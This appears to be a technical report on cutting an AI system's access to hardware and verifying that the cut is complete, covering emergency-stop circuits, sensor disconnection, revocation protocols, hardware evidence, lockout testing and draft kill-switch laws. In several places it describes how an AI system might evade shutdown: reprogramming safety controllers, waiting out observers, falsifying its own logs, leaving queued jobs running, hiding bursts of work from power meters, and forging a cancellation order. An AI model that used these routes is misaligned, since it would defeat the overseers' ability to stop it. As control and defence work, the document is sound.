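The standard also sets a minimum reliability. *ISO13850*, by the emergency-stop button maker IDEC, gives it as performance level c. That level allows up to three dangerous failures in a million hours, or about one in 38 years for a machine that runs continuously. This seems adequate for one machine, but an operator with 1,000 of them could have about 26 such failures a year and still meet the level. The figure covers only faults, not the risk that an AI system able to change the stop circuit's settings will do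 so.

### Keeping the stop circuit out of the AI system's reach

Werner and colleagues list five ways to remove torque from a motor. Two use a contactor (a large electrically operated switch), one between the mains and the drive and the other between the drive and the motor. The other three block the drive's pulses, withdraw its "enable" signal, or set its requested speed to zero.

In an ordinary factory, any of these can form part of a suitable design. When the operator is trying to stop an AI system, it matters how each signal reaches the drive. If the AI system normally sets the motor's speed, a request for zero speed through the same controller lasts only until the AI system's next command. A contactor with its own wiring keeps the motor off whatever speed the AI system requests.

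Safety equipment usually provides a separate way to stop a machine. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* requires an external safety controller or relay to switch the drive's safe-torque-off input. *Robot stopping functions*, part of a safety manual for industrial robots, describes dedicated safety inputs and protocols for emergency stops. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have an emergency stop that is independent of its protective stop, which a light curtain or similar device triggers.

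Separate wires are not enough if the AI system can reprogram the devices they connect. Suppose a safety controller has its own cable to the drive, but engineers load its program over the factory network from the computer where the AI system runs. The stop then depends on that computer, although the stop signal never passes through it. The operator should trace the circuit from the button to the motor and check who can change each component's program or settings. A simple protection is a key switch on the controller that allows changes only while someone has it turned.

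An operator can stop a machine remotely by connecting an out-of-band receiver to a spare safety input. The stop button on the machine should still work if the receiver fails. An intruder could also use the receiver to stop the machine, but if the receiver can only stop it, the intruder gains much less than control of the motors.

Restarting has to be a separate, deliberate act. If releasing the stop button also started the machine, a worker who had pressed it because a colleague's sleeve was caught could injure the colleague while trying to help. Under ISO 13850, a reset permits a restart but doesn't start the machine. Werner and colleagues say a person should be able to reset the stop only where it was triggered, so that they can check whether the area is clear. IDEC also quotes a rule that the machine's instructions must require an inspection before anyone releases the button, to find out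 why it was pressed.

After a shutdown order, restoring the AI system's access should be a third step, separate from resetting the stop and from starting the machine. For example, staff may need to move a robot arm manually to free a product, and they should be able to do so without restoring the AI system's access to the arm.

### The order for a machine with sensors and motors

Consider a driverless warehouse truck that is moving at 1.5 metres a second with a pallet raised on its forks. The AI system plans its route from a camera and a laser scanner. A separate safety controller can read the scanner and the wheel-speed sensors, and can operate the brakes and forks. When the shutdown order arrives, the steps are as follows:

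1. The safety controller refuses all further commands from the AI system and discards any that are waiting, including the rest of the planned route.
2. The safety controller brings the truck to a halt, using the scanner to avoid people and obstacles, and lowers the pallet.
3. The operator cuts the camera and scanner data going to the AI system, but leaves the safety controller's own connection to the scanner working. If the two connections are separate, this can happen at the same time as the first step.
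4. Once the wheels have stopped and the pallet is down, the safety controller applies the parking brake and removes power from the motors.
5. The operator cuts access on the AI system's computer as on any other server, and switches off the sensors that nobody needs.

If the truck brakes at one metre per second squared, it stops in 1.5 seconds and about 1.1 metres. If the operator cut all its power at once, and the truck had no brake that closes by itself, it might slow at only 0.2 metres per second squared, rolling for 7.5 seconds and 5.6 metres with its scanner off. A lease that runs out while the truck is moving should therefore start these steps instead of cutting the motor's power directly.

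Commands are cut off before sensors because an AI system that can steer without its camera is more dangerous than one that can see but not steer. Losing a sensor signal can also start a movement. Werner and colleagues explain that automatic machines often begin the next production step when a sensor detects a workpiece in position, and warn that people working on a machine can trigger such a sensor by accident. Unplugging the sensor could have the same effect if the machine treats a missing signal as "ready".

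The third step is difficult if the AI system and the safety controller both receive the same camera's signal through the AI system's computer. Cutting the signal would leave the safety controller without the camera's images, but leaving it connected would let the AI system keep watching and possibly alter what the safety controller receives. The operator can avoid this by splitting the signal before it reaches that computer or by giving the safety controller its own sensor.

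It is harder to decide how capable the safety controller should be. A controller that only brakes can be small and well tested, but it would leave a car standing in a motorway lane. One that can find the hard shoulder and pull over needs to recognise lanes and other vehicles, so it may itself be a large AI system with its own faults. The simple controller is clearly better in a warehouse, where standing still is usually safe. On a motorway, the more capable one is probably worth having, with the simple one as a backup. Using a second copy of the AI system being shut down as the controller would defeat the purpose, because both copies could fail in the same way.

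### Disconnecting a microphone or camera

Most sensors can lose power without hurting anyone, so the operator can usually choose whichever cut is hardest to undo. Apple's laptops offer a familiar example. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes how closing the lid turns off the built-in microphone:

1. A sensor detects that the lid has closed.
2. It sends a signal through a simple circuit that nobody can reprogram.
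3. After a delay of up to half a second, the circuit cuts either the microphone's data lines or an input that it needs in order to work, such as its clock signal.

Apple says that on models where hardware alone disables the microphone, no software or firmware can turn it on while the lid is closed, even software with full control of the operating system. This is Apple's own description of its design, but an outside engineer could check such a circuit much more easily than an operating system.

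A circuit that disconnects a laptop's microphone when the lid is closed covers very little. The microphone works again when someone opens the lid, and the circuit doesn't disconnect headsets or other external microphones. It also leaves the camera connected, because the closed lid blocks the camera's view. A lens cap blocks a security camera's view in much the same way, but if the camera has a microphone, the operator has to disconnect that too. If the camera is easy to reach, unplugging its cable is simpler and cuts off both video and sound.

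Revoking software permission is more convenient because an operator can block one program and leave the sensor on for others. But a program that already has the sensor open may keep using it, and an AI system with administrator rights could undo the change.

A camera's indicator light doesn't cut off access, but it is useful evidence of whether the camera is on if the sensor cannot receive power without the light coming on. If firmware controls the light separately, the light being off may mean only that the firmware has turned it off. Even a working light doesn't show who is receiving the pictures. If a security guard is still using the camera, the light will stay on after the AI system has lost its access.

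Robots can have sensors other than cameras. OSHA's list includes sensors for touch, distance, tilt, location and motor movement. If a robot arm's camera were unplugged, an AI system could still get a rough idea of the arm's surroundings from the force on its joints.

### Copies of a stream

By the time a shutdown order arrives, a camera's pictures may have gone to a recorder, a cloud service and another company. Disconnecting the camera stops new pictures for all of them. If the operator only removes the AI system from the list of recipients, another recipient may still send it the pictures. The operator can either disconnect the camera or check that no remaining recipient forwards the pictures to the AI system.

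Some of the delay may come from buffers. If a video server keeps the last 30 seconds of footage so viewers can rewind, the AI system could still watch it after the camera is off. The operator should also close the AI system's connection to the server.

Disconnecting a camera does not remove the recordings already stored. Eight hours of video at 4 megabits a second take up 14.4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick, so copies may be almost anywhere. The operator can ask known recipients to block the AI system's access to their copies, and to delete them once investigators no longer need them.

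An order that covers only hardware can be complete while stored copies of the camera's pictures exist, because the copies don't give the AI system access to the camera. But if a recipient still relays live pictures to the AI system, the system still has access, and the order isn't complete until the relay stops.

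## Checking that access has ended

After cutting access, the operator has to confirm that the AI system can no longer use the hardware. Watching the devices for activity isn't enough, because an open channel that the AI system isn't using looks the same as a closed one.

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) withdrew a live agent's permission to change files and database records, but kept the withdrawal from reaching the components that enforced it. The agent therefore still had access in all 20 runs. In two runs it made no further requests, and in two others its requests changed nothing. Anyone who watched only the files and the database would have wrongly counted those four runs as successful revocations.

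Watching for longer helps less than one might expect. Suppose an agent uses a channel once an hour on average, at random times. The chance that it doesn't use the channel during ten minutes of watching is

$$e^{-10/60} \approx 85\%.$$

After three hours the chance is still about 5 per cent. An AI system that expects someone to be watching could wait until they stop.

### Three verdicts

Zhu and Wang allow three answers to the question of whether a withdrawn authority has lost its effect:

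- "Quiescent" means that complete evidence rules out any new effect under that authority, at every place on an agreed list.
- "Not quiescent" means that reliable evidence shows something still live, such as an open task or a message in transit.
- "Indeterminate" means that the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and nobody has found a live path.

If the evidence shows one live task and has gaps elsewhere, the verdict is "not quiescent". The shutdown order remains unfulfilled under either of the last two verdicts. The operator needs to cut off any live task, and to resolve any gap by getting better evidence or by cutting access widely enough that the evidence is unnecessary.

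Neither of these verdicts changes to "quiescent" just because time has passed. Suppose the operator asks a remote service for a list of the agent's remaining jobs and gets no answer for an hour. The service may have no jobs left, or it may have one set for tomorrow morning that can still start a motor. The operator can't tell these cases apart, so a rule that declares success in the first case will also wrongly declare it in the second.

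Zhu and Wang prove this for any service that offers neither a complete list of its work nor a way to block it. They also rule out declaring success based on retries, a majority vote or the agent's own assurance that it has stopped.

When a lease expires, the device itself starts refusing requests. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that access has ended if the clock is trustworthy and the limits on clock error and delay are known. A timeout means only that the operator has stopped waiting, and it changes nothing at the device. It is still useful for deciding when to try something stronger, such as cutting the power.

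### A finished process with a live effect

Zhu and Wang give an example in which an operator cancels an agent's task, revokes the token it started with and sees its process exit, yet the AI system can still act. Before the shutdown, the agent had put a message for a remote worker program in a queue that survives restarts, and had made a reservation with an outside provider.

Because the queue had already accepted the message, the worker can still pick it up and carry out the reservation. If the reservation were for an hour on a rented accelerator, the accelerator could start work for an agent that no longer exists.

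The three observations cover one cancellation request, one credential and one process, but not the queue. More observations of the same kind, such as a second confirmation of the cancellation, would not cover the queue either.

### From withdrawn authority to signed reports

Zhu and Wang's protocol closes this gap in four main steps.

1. Retire the authority. Every grant of access carries a version number. The service that issues grants records the shutdown and raises the number, after which nobody can issue or extend access under the old one. The same record fixes the list of places, connections and messages that the later steps must cover.
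2. Install a fence at each place where effects occur. A fence is a rule at the receiving end, for example in a queue or a motor controller, that refuses anything relying on the old number. Each place also writes a receipt for every relevant request that it accepted before its fence took effect.
3. Account for every message between parts of the system. Each message has its own identifier and must end in exactly one way: the receiver accepts it as a listed task, a fence refuses it, or it expires under an enforced deadline.
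4. Combine signed reports. Each place signs a report on its fence, its remaining work and its messages. A separate verifier checks that the reports concern the same shutdown, cover the whole list and agree with each other.

After the first step, the AI system's existing access keeps working until each fence is in place. Some requests will arrive while news of the shutdown is still spreading, and each place sorts them by their order in its own log. This avoids comparing clocks on different machines, a common source of mistakes.

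The third step tracks individual messages because the number sent can match the number received while a message is still on its way. Suppose the agent sends one message to start a pump and another to open a valve, and the network delays the first and delivers the second twice. Two messages are sent and two arrive, but the message to start the pump is still on its way.

The list in the first step is hard to compile after the order arrives. Lu proposes that the environment an agent runs in should record each piece of work when the agent starts or delegates it, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. An operator with such a record would have much less to reconstruct.

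A "quiescent" verdict excludes new effects, but a request that a device accepted before its fence may still run to completion. If an accelerator accepted a 12-hour computation one second before the fence, the verdict could be "quiescent" while the accelerator ran for another 12 hours. Letting a request finish may be reasonable for a payment that has already gone through, but it doesn't satisfy an order to end the use of an accelerator. The operator should treat the receipts from the second step as a list of operations to abort.

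### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, and all of them gave the results they had specified beforehand. Of the 11 cases that reached a verdict, six were quiescent, three were not quiescent and two were indeterminate. The other six tested cancellation by itself, or whether the software refused invalid steps such as reopening a message that had already ended.

Two of the cases cover faults that an operator is likely to meet. In one, the software restarted after installing the fence, and the fence stayed in force. In the other, a second process had read the system's records before the shutdown and tried to act on its old copy afterwards. The software made it read the current records first and then refused the action.

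They also wrote a separate checker that shares no code with the main software. Its results matched all 17 of the originals, and it rejected 44 records that they had deliberately falsified. One of these records moved the sending of a message to after the shutdown. They recalculated the checksums each time, so the checker had to detect that the events made no sense and couldn't rely on a mismatched checksum.

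This is good evidence that the software does what its designers intended, but weaker evidence about real systems, because the same two people designed the protocol, the cases and the falsified records, and the "effects" were only entries in a local file. The protocol covers registered places and not physical activity, so a "quiescent" verdict could be correct while a motor was still coasting.

Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) focuses on judging the evidence. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee groups the evidence under authority, execution, commitment and operational state, and checks it against a stated specification of what counts as closed. For a robot arm, someone using these headings might ask whether the AI system's account still works, whether any of its programs are running, whether the arm has accepted a movement command it hasn't yet carried out, and what state the arm's controller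 is in.

Lee's method doesn't carry out the shutdown, so Zhu and Wang regard it as a complement to theirs, which does that and gathers the evidence. An inspector could use a specification like Lee's to judge another company's shutdown without running that company's systems. It would also help an operator decide beforehand which records to keep. But someone still has to check whether the submitted evidence is true.

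### Sent, stored and enforced

Liu and colleagues tested a similar problem on real networked servers. Their agents' requests passed through gateways, programs that check each request before letting it take effect. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender puts it in a queue.
3. The receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver checks it and stores it permanently.
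5. Every gateway starts refusing the withdrawn access and returns a receipt.
6. No forbidden effect occurs during a stated period.

An operator's console might reasonably display "revoked" after any of the first four stages, even though the AI system may still have all its access. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, eight gateways ran on separate servers, and two receivers each passed revocations to four of them. The researchers blocked the connection from one receiver to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but 112 of 225 test requests went through, and all 112 took effect.

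The result was the same in each of 30 rounds and on a second set of servers. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every request. The researchers had assigned 112 requests to the blocked gateways, so that number doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice. The experiment does show that a revocation can be stored and still have no effect at half the places that should enforce it.

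Gateway receipts are better evidence but can still be insufficient. Liu and colleagues designed eight cases to test their six-stage monitor. Only one case was a complete revocation. A rule that accepted storage as completion wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that accepted gateway receipts wrongly passed five, including three in which a forbidden request had gone through or taken effect. Checking all six stages produced no errors, but because the cases were designed to test the monitor, this result is less informative than the failures of the simpler rules.

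Their monitor also keeps a violation on record even if a late receipt arrives. An operator should do the same. If the camera sent a picture to the AI system 40 seconds after the supposed cut, the report that access had ended was wrong, and closing the channel at 50 seconds doesn't change that.

The IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, similarly distinguishes between receiving an instruction, enforcing it and observing its effect. It also allows for bounded negative observations, which are statements that something did not happen within stated limits. "No requests reached the motor controller between 14:00 and 14:10" is more useful than "the AI system has stopped" because another person can see what the observer did and didn't cover.

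### Evidence from the hardware

Most of this evidence comes from software. To confirm that a device has stopped, an operator can also check the device itself, its network connection and its power supply. The table ranks the evidence roughly from least to most independent of the AI system.

| Evidence | What the AI system would have to control to falsify it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the agent's software | That software | Anything the software leaves out, changes or never knew |
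| Reading the device's registers | The server's kernel or driver | Other open paths, and values left over from before a failure |
| Deliberately trying the revoked path | The kernel, or the component that answers the request | Any path, account or time that nobody tried |
| Traffic counters on a network switch | The switch's management system | Traffic inside the server or over NVLink, and open paths that are idle |
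| Power readings at the outlet | The meter or the system that collects its readings | Short bursts of work, and devices with another power supply |
| Attestation after a reset | The device's firmware or signing keys | Other devices, and changes after the device signed its report |
| Physical inspection | The inspector, or what the inspector sees | Wireless links, hidden cables and copies in other buildings |

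Evidence can be more independent without being more informative. For example, an inspector can confirm that a cable is disconnected, but can't tell whether the agent left a job running on a rented server. It makes sense to choose two kinds of evidence that would be wrong for different reasons, such as a register reading and a power reading from a meter on a separate network.

Most of these checks are also better at finding live access than at ruling it out. If a switch counts a gigabyte of traffic from a server that should be disconnected, something is wrong. A low count is ambiguous, because a command to start a motor may take fewer than 100 bytes and would not stand out among the routine messages that network equipment exchanges. The operator learns more by disabling the port and confirming that the link is down.

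The agent's own log should rank last. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that a compromised or faulty agent can omit, alter or invent entries in its own log, and proposes that the service receiving each action issue a receipt instead. Such a receipt is much harder for the agent to falsify. But someone may still withhold it, as Liu and colleagues note, so a missing receipt doesn't establish that nothing happened.

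Reading a register is more direct, but the reading usually comes through the same kernel that cut off access. If the AI system might have altered the kernel, the operator should read the register another way, for example through the management controller.

Attestation is a signed report from a device about its identity and the firmware and settings it started with. The operator sends a fresh random number and checks that the signed report includes it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. Software on the server can't forge the signature without the device's key. If the operator trusts the device's maker, the report is strong evidence that a particular device restarted in a known state. The operator needs other evidence to establish what happened after the restart.

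### What a power meter can miss

Power readings are attractive because every computation uses electricity and the meter can be entirely separate from the server. But averages can hide a surprising amount of work. Suppose an accelerator draws 70 watts when idle and 700 at its peak. If it works at full power for 1 per cent of the time, its average power rises by

$$0.01 \times (700 - 70) = 6.3\ \text{watts}.$$

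One per cent of a day is more than 14 minutes of computing at full speed. If the accelerator is in a rack that draws 20 kilowatts, a meter accurate to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 200 watts, about 30 times the increase. Changes in fan speed might also hide it.

More frequent readings on each accelerator's own supply would help. A burst of work lasting several seconds would appear as a jump of 630 watts. But if the accelerator worked for only 10 milliseconds in every second, a meter that averaged over each second would show just 76 watts, compared with 70 when idle. The accelerator's own power sensor may react faster, but the operator normally reads it through the driver, which makes the reading somewhat less independent.

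Cutting the accelerator's power is easier to verify than a software cut, because the meter has to distinguish 0 watts from 70 rather than 70 from 76. This is a reason to prefer a power cut where the consequences are acceptable, even if a software cut would probably have worked.

### Isolate, lock, then try to start it

People who repair dangerous machines have a similar problem, since a machine that is standing still may be about to start. Under the US rule, OSHA standard 1910.147 (usually called lockout), workers shut the machine down, isolate it from its energy sources, lock the isolating switches, release any stored energy and then check that the isolation has worked. To check, someone typically makes sure nobody is near the machine and then presses its normal start button. If it doesn't start, they return the control to "off" so that the machine won't start when the power comes back.

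Two details of the rule are especially useful for shutdown orders. First, a push button doesn't count as an isolating device, because it only sends a signal to the control circuit and an isolating device must physically stop the energy. By the same reasoning, isolating an AI system means physically cutting the power, for example by opening a power switch, rather than sending the agent a "stop" command. Second, each worker normally attaches a personal lock, and the machine can't restart until everyone has removed theirs. After a shutdown order, an investigator and a safety engineer could each put a lock on the power switch, so that neither could restore the AI system's access without the other.

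To apply the method to an AI system, the operator can use a small test program in place of the agent:

1. Before any shutdown order comes, confirm that the program can make a harmless request over the path, such as asking a camera for one picture.
2. After the order, isolate the device and lock the isolation so that the AI system's accounts can't reverse it.
3. Deal with in-flight operations, which correspond to the machine's stored energy.
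4. Run the same program from the same server, with the same account and the same kind of access that the AI system had.
5. Check that the request failed because something refused it, then remove the program and its access.

The test in the first step matters because a request can fail for reasons unrelated to the cut. The address might be wrong, or the camera might already have been broken. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues guarded against this by confirming that all 225 requests took effect before they revoked access.

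A refusal is also better evidence than no answer, for the same reason that a timeout doesn't count as success. If the operator has cut the power or unplugged the cable, nothing can refuse the request, so the evidence has to come from the open switch or the meter.

The test request has to be safe even if the system still has access. For a robot arm, the program might send a request for the arm's position while everyone stays clear. But the controller might reject that request and still accept a command to move, so the operator should also test movement once a brake or support holds the arm.

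If dangerous energy could build up again, the rule also requires workers to keep checking. An AI system's access to hardware can also return, such as when a scheduler restarts a job or an engineer restores a setting. Repeating the test every few minutes, and after any restart or repair, would catch many of these cases, even if the reason access came back is unknown.

### Workloads that the operator can't inspect

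Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect customers who rent servers, but this also hides an AI system from the operator trying to check it. The operator can still end the virtual machine, reset the GPU or cut the power, but can't first look inside the virtual machine to see which jobs are waiting or where the agent has sent its passwords.

NVIDIA's GPUs start a new protected session only after a reset that scrubs them, so a new session gives the operator some useful evidence that the AI system's access has ended. The operator can end the old guest, reset the GPU and start a trusted guest with no connection to the AI system. If the new guest can set up a protected session and the GPU's attestation is valid, the GPU has almost certainly been reset and scrubbed. This evidence covers one GPU and relies on NVIDIA's firmware, so the operator has to repeat the check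 for each GPU and look elsewhere for other copies of the model.

NVIDIA also describes a "ready-state", which the driver sets to record whether the system has passed attestation. If someone later sets it to 0, the driver fails to load, and only resetting the whole virtual machine fixes this. Ending the guest from the host is a safer way to cut off access than changing the ready-state. The driver runs inside the guest, since NVIDIA tells operators not to install it on the host, so an operator who used the ready-state would be relying on the system under investigation.

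Confidential computing removes a few channels from the inventory. NVIDIA's protected modes don't support direct transfers between GPUs and network cards. One of these modes also blocks GPUs from using each other's memory, but another allows it, so the operator should find out which mode was in force.

### Proving that memory is empty

In 2010, Perito and Tsudik proposed a way for a small device to prove that it has erased its memory, even if malicious software might be running on it. The verifier sends enough random data to fill all of the device's memory. The device then has to return a checksum that depends on all the data and on a key that arrives last. Without the key, it can't calculate the checksum as the data comes in and discard the data as it goes. To answer correctly, it has to store everything, which leaves no room for what was there before.

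An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory would need 80 gigabytes of random data. Over a link that carries 64 gigabytes a second, sending it would take at least

$$\frac{80}{64} = 1.25\ \text{seconds},$$

plus the time to calculate the checksum. That is fast enough to be practical, but the proof depends on knowing how much memory the device has. If the accelerator had another 50 megabytes in its caches that the verifier hadn't counted, up to 50 megabytes of old data could survive. That is far too small for a large model's weights, but plenty for a password or a list of instructions.

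The device must also have no outside help during the test. If it could reach another accelerator over NVLink, it could store the random data there and keep its own memory unchanged. The operator would have to cut the other connections first and would still need separate evidence that they were closed. The test also erases any data in the accelerator's memory that investigators might want, so it is probably best run later, before the operator gives the accelerator to someone else.

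### Checking thousands of servers

Inspecting every server in a large fleet by hand could take weeks, so an operator may want to inspect a random sample. Suppose inspectors check 300 servers and find that all of them are disconnected. If a fraction $p$ of the fleet were still connected, the chance of this result would be about $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

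The operator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of the servers remain connected. In a fleet of 10,000, that is still up to 100 servers, any of which might be running the AI system.

The calculation assumes that every inspection is correct. If inspectors overlook one in ten connected servers, the limit rises to about 110. The calculation also assumes that the servers are chosen at random. Checking 300 servers in the nearest hall would be easier, but finding none connected there would be poor evidence about the other halls. The operator should choose the sample after cutting off access, and keep the list where the AI system can't read it.

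Random sampling is particularly bad at finding a single server that is still connected. If there is one among 10,000, inspecting 300 at random has only a 3 per cent chance of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors would need to check 9,500, which is nearly as much work as checking them all.

The operator should instead check every server automatically, for example by reading the on/off status of its switch port and power outlet, and use the 300 inspections to test whether those readings are accurate. If an inspector finds even one server running from an outlet that reads as off, the operator can no longer rely on the readings for the other 9,700.

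## Authority to order the cut, and tests before it is needed

An inspector who finds a server running after a shutdown order has to know whether the order covered that server. If the order was only "shut down the agent immediately", the inspector can't tell, and the operator may have shut down only what was most convenient. Whoever writes the order should settle questions like this beforehand, because the operator will have little time to ask.

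### What a usable order specifies

Suppose an agent runs on server 14, watches a loading bay through a camera and controls a robot arm. The table compares vague wording with wording an operator could follow and an inspector could check.

| Subject | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| System | "The agent" | Every process, job and copy running under the agent's account, and anything they started |
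| Hardware | "Its hardware" | The accelerators in server 14, the loading-bay camera, robot arm 2, and any other device the agent can use |
| Deadline | "Immediately" | No device accepts the agent's commands after 14:05, and the arm is in its safe state by 14:06 |
| Evidence | "Confirm when done" | For each device, a refused test request or an open power switch, checked by someone who did not make the cut |
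| Preservation | "Keep all records" | The weights file and the logs, plus the server's memory if copying it does not delay the cut |
| Restoring access | Not mentioned | Two named people must approve it in writing |

The phrase "any other device" covers channels that nobody knew about when they wrote the order. It could also cover other people's equipment, so the order should limit the phrase to devices the operator controls and require a report on the rest.

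Some of these requirements can conflict, so the order should specify which comes first. This one puts the cut ahead of copying the memory. The order also needs a number, a time of issue and the issuer's name, so the operator can check that it is genuine and current.

The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is an example of the problems vague wording could cause. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these.

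A company could obey an order to end users' access within minutes by refusing all customer requests. The model could keep running on the accelerators for the company's own staff, and any agents the company ran for itself would keep their devices. An order to stop inference would go further, but it would not clearly cover training, which also uses accelerators. The draft does not define the remaining term, "shut down". One company might take it to mean blocking customers and another might cut the power, and both could confirm in good faith that they had obeyed. Clearer wording would benefit companies too, since disobeying an order could cost them up to $20 million a day.

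### What the laws and proposals require

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate bill with the same name in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

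On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order asking officials and outside experts to recommend by 16 November whether state law should require a kill switch. The order itself does not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

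The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

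Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in machinery, medicine and hiring. The Act is already law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

| Text | Who can order a stop | What must be possible | How someone checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a serious incident | Stopping inference, ending or suspending users' access, and shutting down | The company confirms, then the department verifies by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review |
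| California's recommendations | State officials, if the company fails or refuses to act | Stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access | Independent organisations test the procedures periodically |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | Halting the system in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure | The provider, or in some cases an outside body, assesses the design before sale |

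Neither the House draft nor Article 14 mentions ending a system's access to hardware, so neither requires proof that the access has ended. Article 14 is the closest of the three to machine safety practice because it calls for a safe state. But an AI system can still have access to hardware in a safe state, as it can after an emergency stop.

The House draft has the strongest check after an order, because the government would have to verify the company's confirmation. The order's wording would still affect what the auditors could establish. The draft would also have the department publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and these could define a completed shutdown in terms of hardware.

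The House draft covers only companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A warehouse that runs someone else's model on its own robots would not be covered, even though it controls the motors. California's recommendations would address part of this problem by having developers agree on their containment procedures with cloud providers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. But the experts acknowledge that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

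Under the House draft, incidents during "structured testing" also cannot trigger an order. This exclusion makes sense for a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory, but it is less clear whether it should cover a model that escapes during a test. The draft's definition of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, requires a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ends when the model gets out. While the model was still loose, the company might argue that the exclusion continued to apply.

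### Who may give the order

Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to the company that developed the system. The company knows the system best and can act fastest, but it loses money while the system is off. California's experts would make the company responsible first and let the state act if the company did not. IT Brew adds that when AI is part of a business's software, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT makes the decision. Their contract should specify who decides.

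Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that a login system can show that an agent was technically allowed to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company, which an official could also use to find out where to send a shutdown order. They also argue that no responsible director could authorise an agent that may cause serious harm unless its authority can be revoked. This argument rests on the ordinary law of negligence, so it could apply even where no kill-switch law exists.

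Within an organisation, letting one person order the cut is fast, while requiring several protects against mistakes and manipulation. Suppose three people are on call. Each has a 90 per cent chance of answering within five minutes, and a 1 per cent chance in any year of ordering a needless cut because of a mistake, a deception or a stolen password. If these chances are independent, the results are:

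| Rule | Chance of an order within five minutes | Chance of a needless cut in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | About 3% |
| Any two | 97.2% | About 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | One in a million |

Requiring a second person to approve the order makes needless cuts about 100 times rarer, but raises the risk of getting no order in time from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. In practice the chances are not fully independent, since one convincing forgery could deceive all three people.

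The better rule depends on what each mistake would cost. If $p$ is the chance that the danger is real, $H$ the harm from not cutting when it is, and $W$ the cost of a needless cut, cutting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{W}{W + H}.$$

If a needless cut costs $200,000 and failing to make a necessary one costs $20 million, the cut is worth making once the chance that it is needed exceeds about 1 per cent, so one person should be able to act on a fairly weak suspicion. If a needless cut would also do $20 million of harm to a hospital, that threshold rises to about 50 per cent, and it is worth waiting for a second opinion.

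A good compromise is to let one person make any cut that is easy to reverse, such as blocking the agent's network and device links. A second person would have to agree to anything irreversible, such as destroying equipment. If the second person doesn't answer, the first cut should stay in place.

Restoring access should usually require approval from more people than cutting it, as in Guillotine, because keeping a system off for a few more hours rarely does as much harm as reconnecting a dangerous one. The approvers need to know why the order was given, whether the evidence shows that all access has ended, and what has changed since. They should not be the people responsible for the lost revenue.

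The House draft treats appeals similarly. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order under California's recommendations would also take effect before any court reviewed it. A court could suspend the order, and the state would have to lift it once the imminent danger had passed. Lifting an order removes the duty to keep the system off, but it should not automatically switch anything back on.

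### Theft and misuse of the switch

Anyone who can trigger the switch can halt a business, or demand money not to. A burglar might use it to disable an AI system that watches for break-ins. The switch therefore needs at least as much protection as the systems it controls, and every use should go into a log that the person who triggered the switch can't alter.

An attacker can cause a cut without access to the switch if the operator will act on a forged order. The 1 per cent threshold makes this easier, because an operator who follows it will act on orders that are probably false. Strict identity checks would help, but they would also delay genuine orders. It is usually better to make a narrow, reversible cut first, then telephone the person who supposedly gave the order, using a number from the operator's own records. Recognising the voice isn't enough, since software can imitate voices well.

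Cancelling a shutdown order needs stronger checks than issuing one, because a forged cancellation is more dangerous than a forged order. If an AI system could send a convincing message that the order had been a mistake, it might get its hardware back without defeating any technical control.

Officials could also misuse a legal shutdown power, for example to punish a company or help its competitor. The House draft would require the government's action to be proportionate to the incident and the Secretary to report each order to Congress. California's experts recommend using the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and investigating after every order. These safeguards mostly take effect after an order is issued, so a company could still lose several days of business to an unjustified one.

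Under the House draft, freedom-of-information laws would also not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit. This would keep details of the switch away from attackers but make it harder for outsiders to learn whether the switch works.

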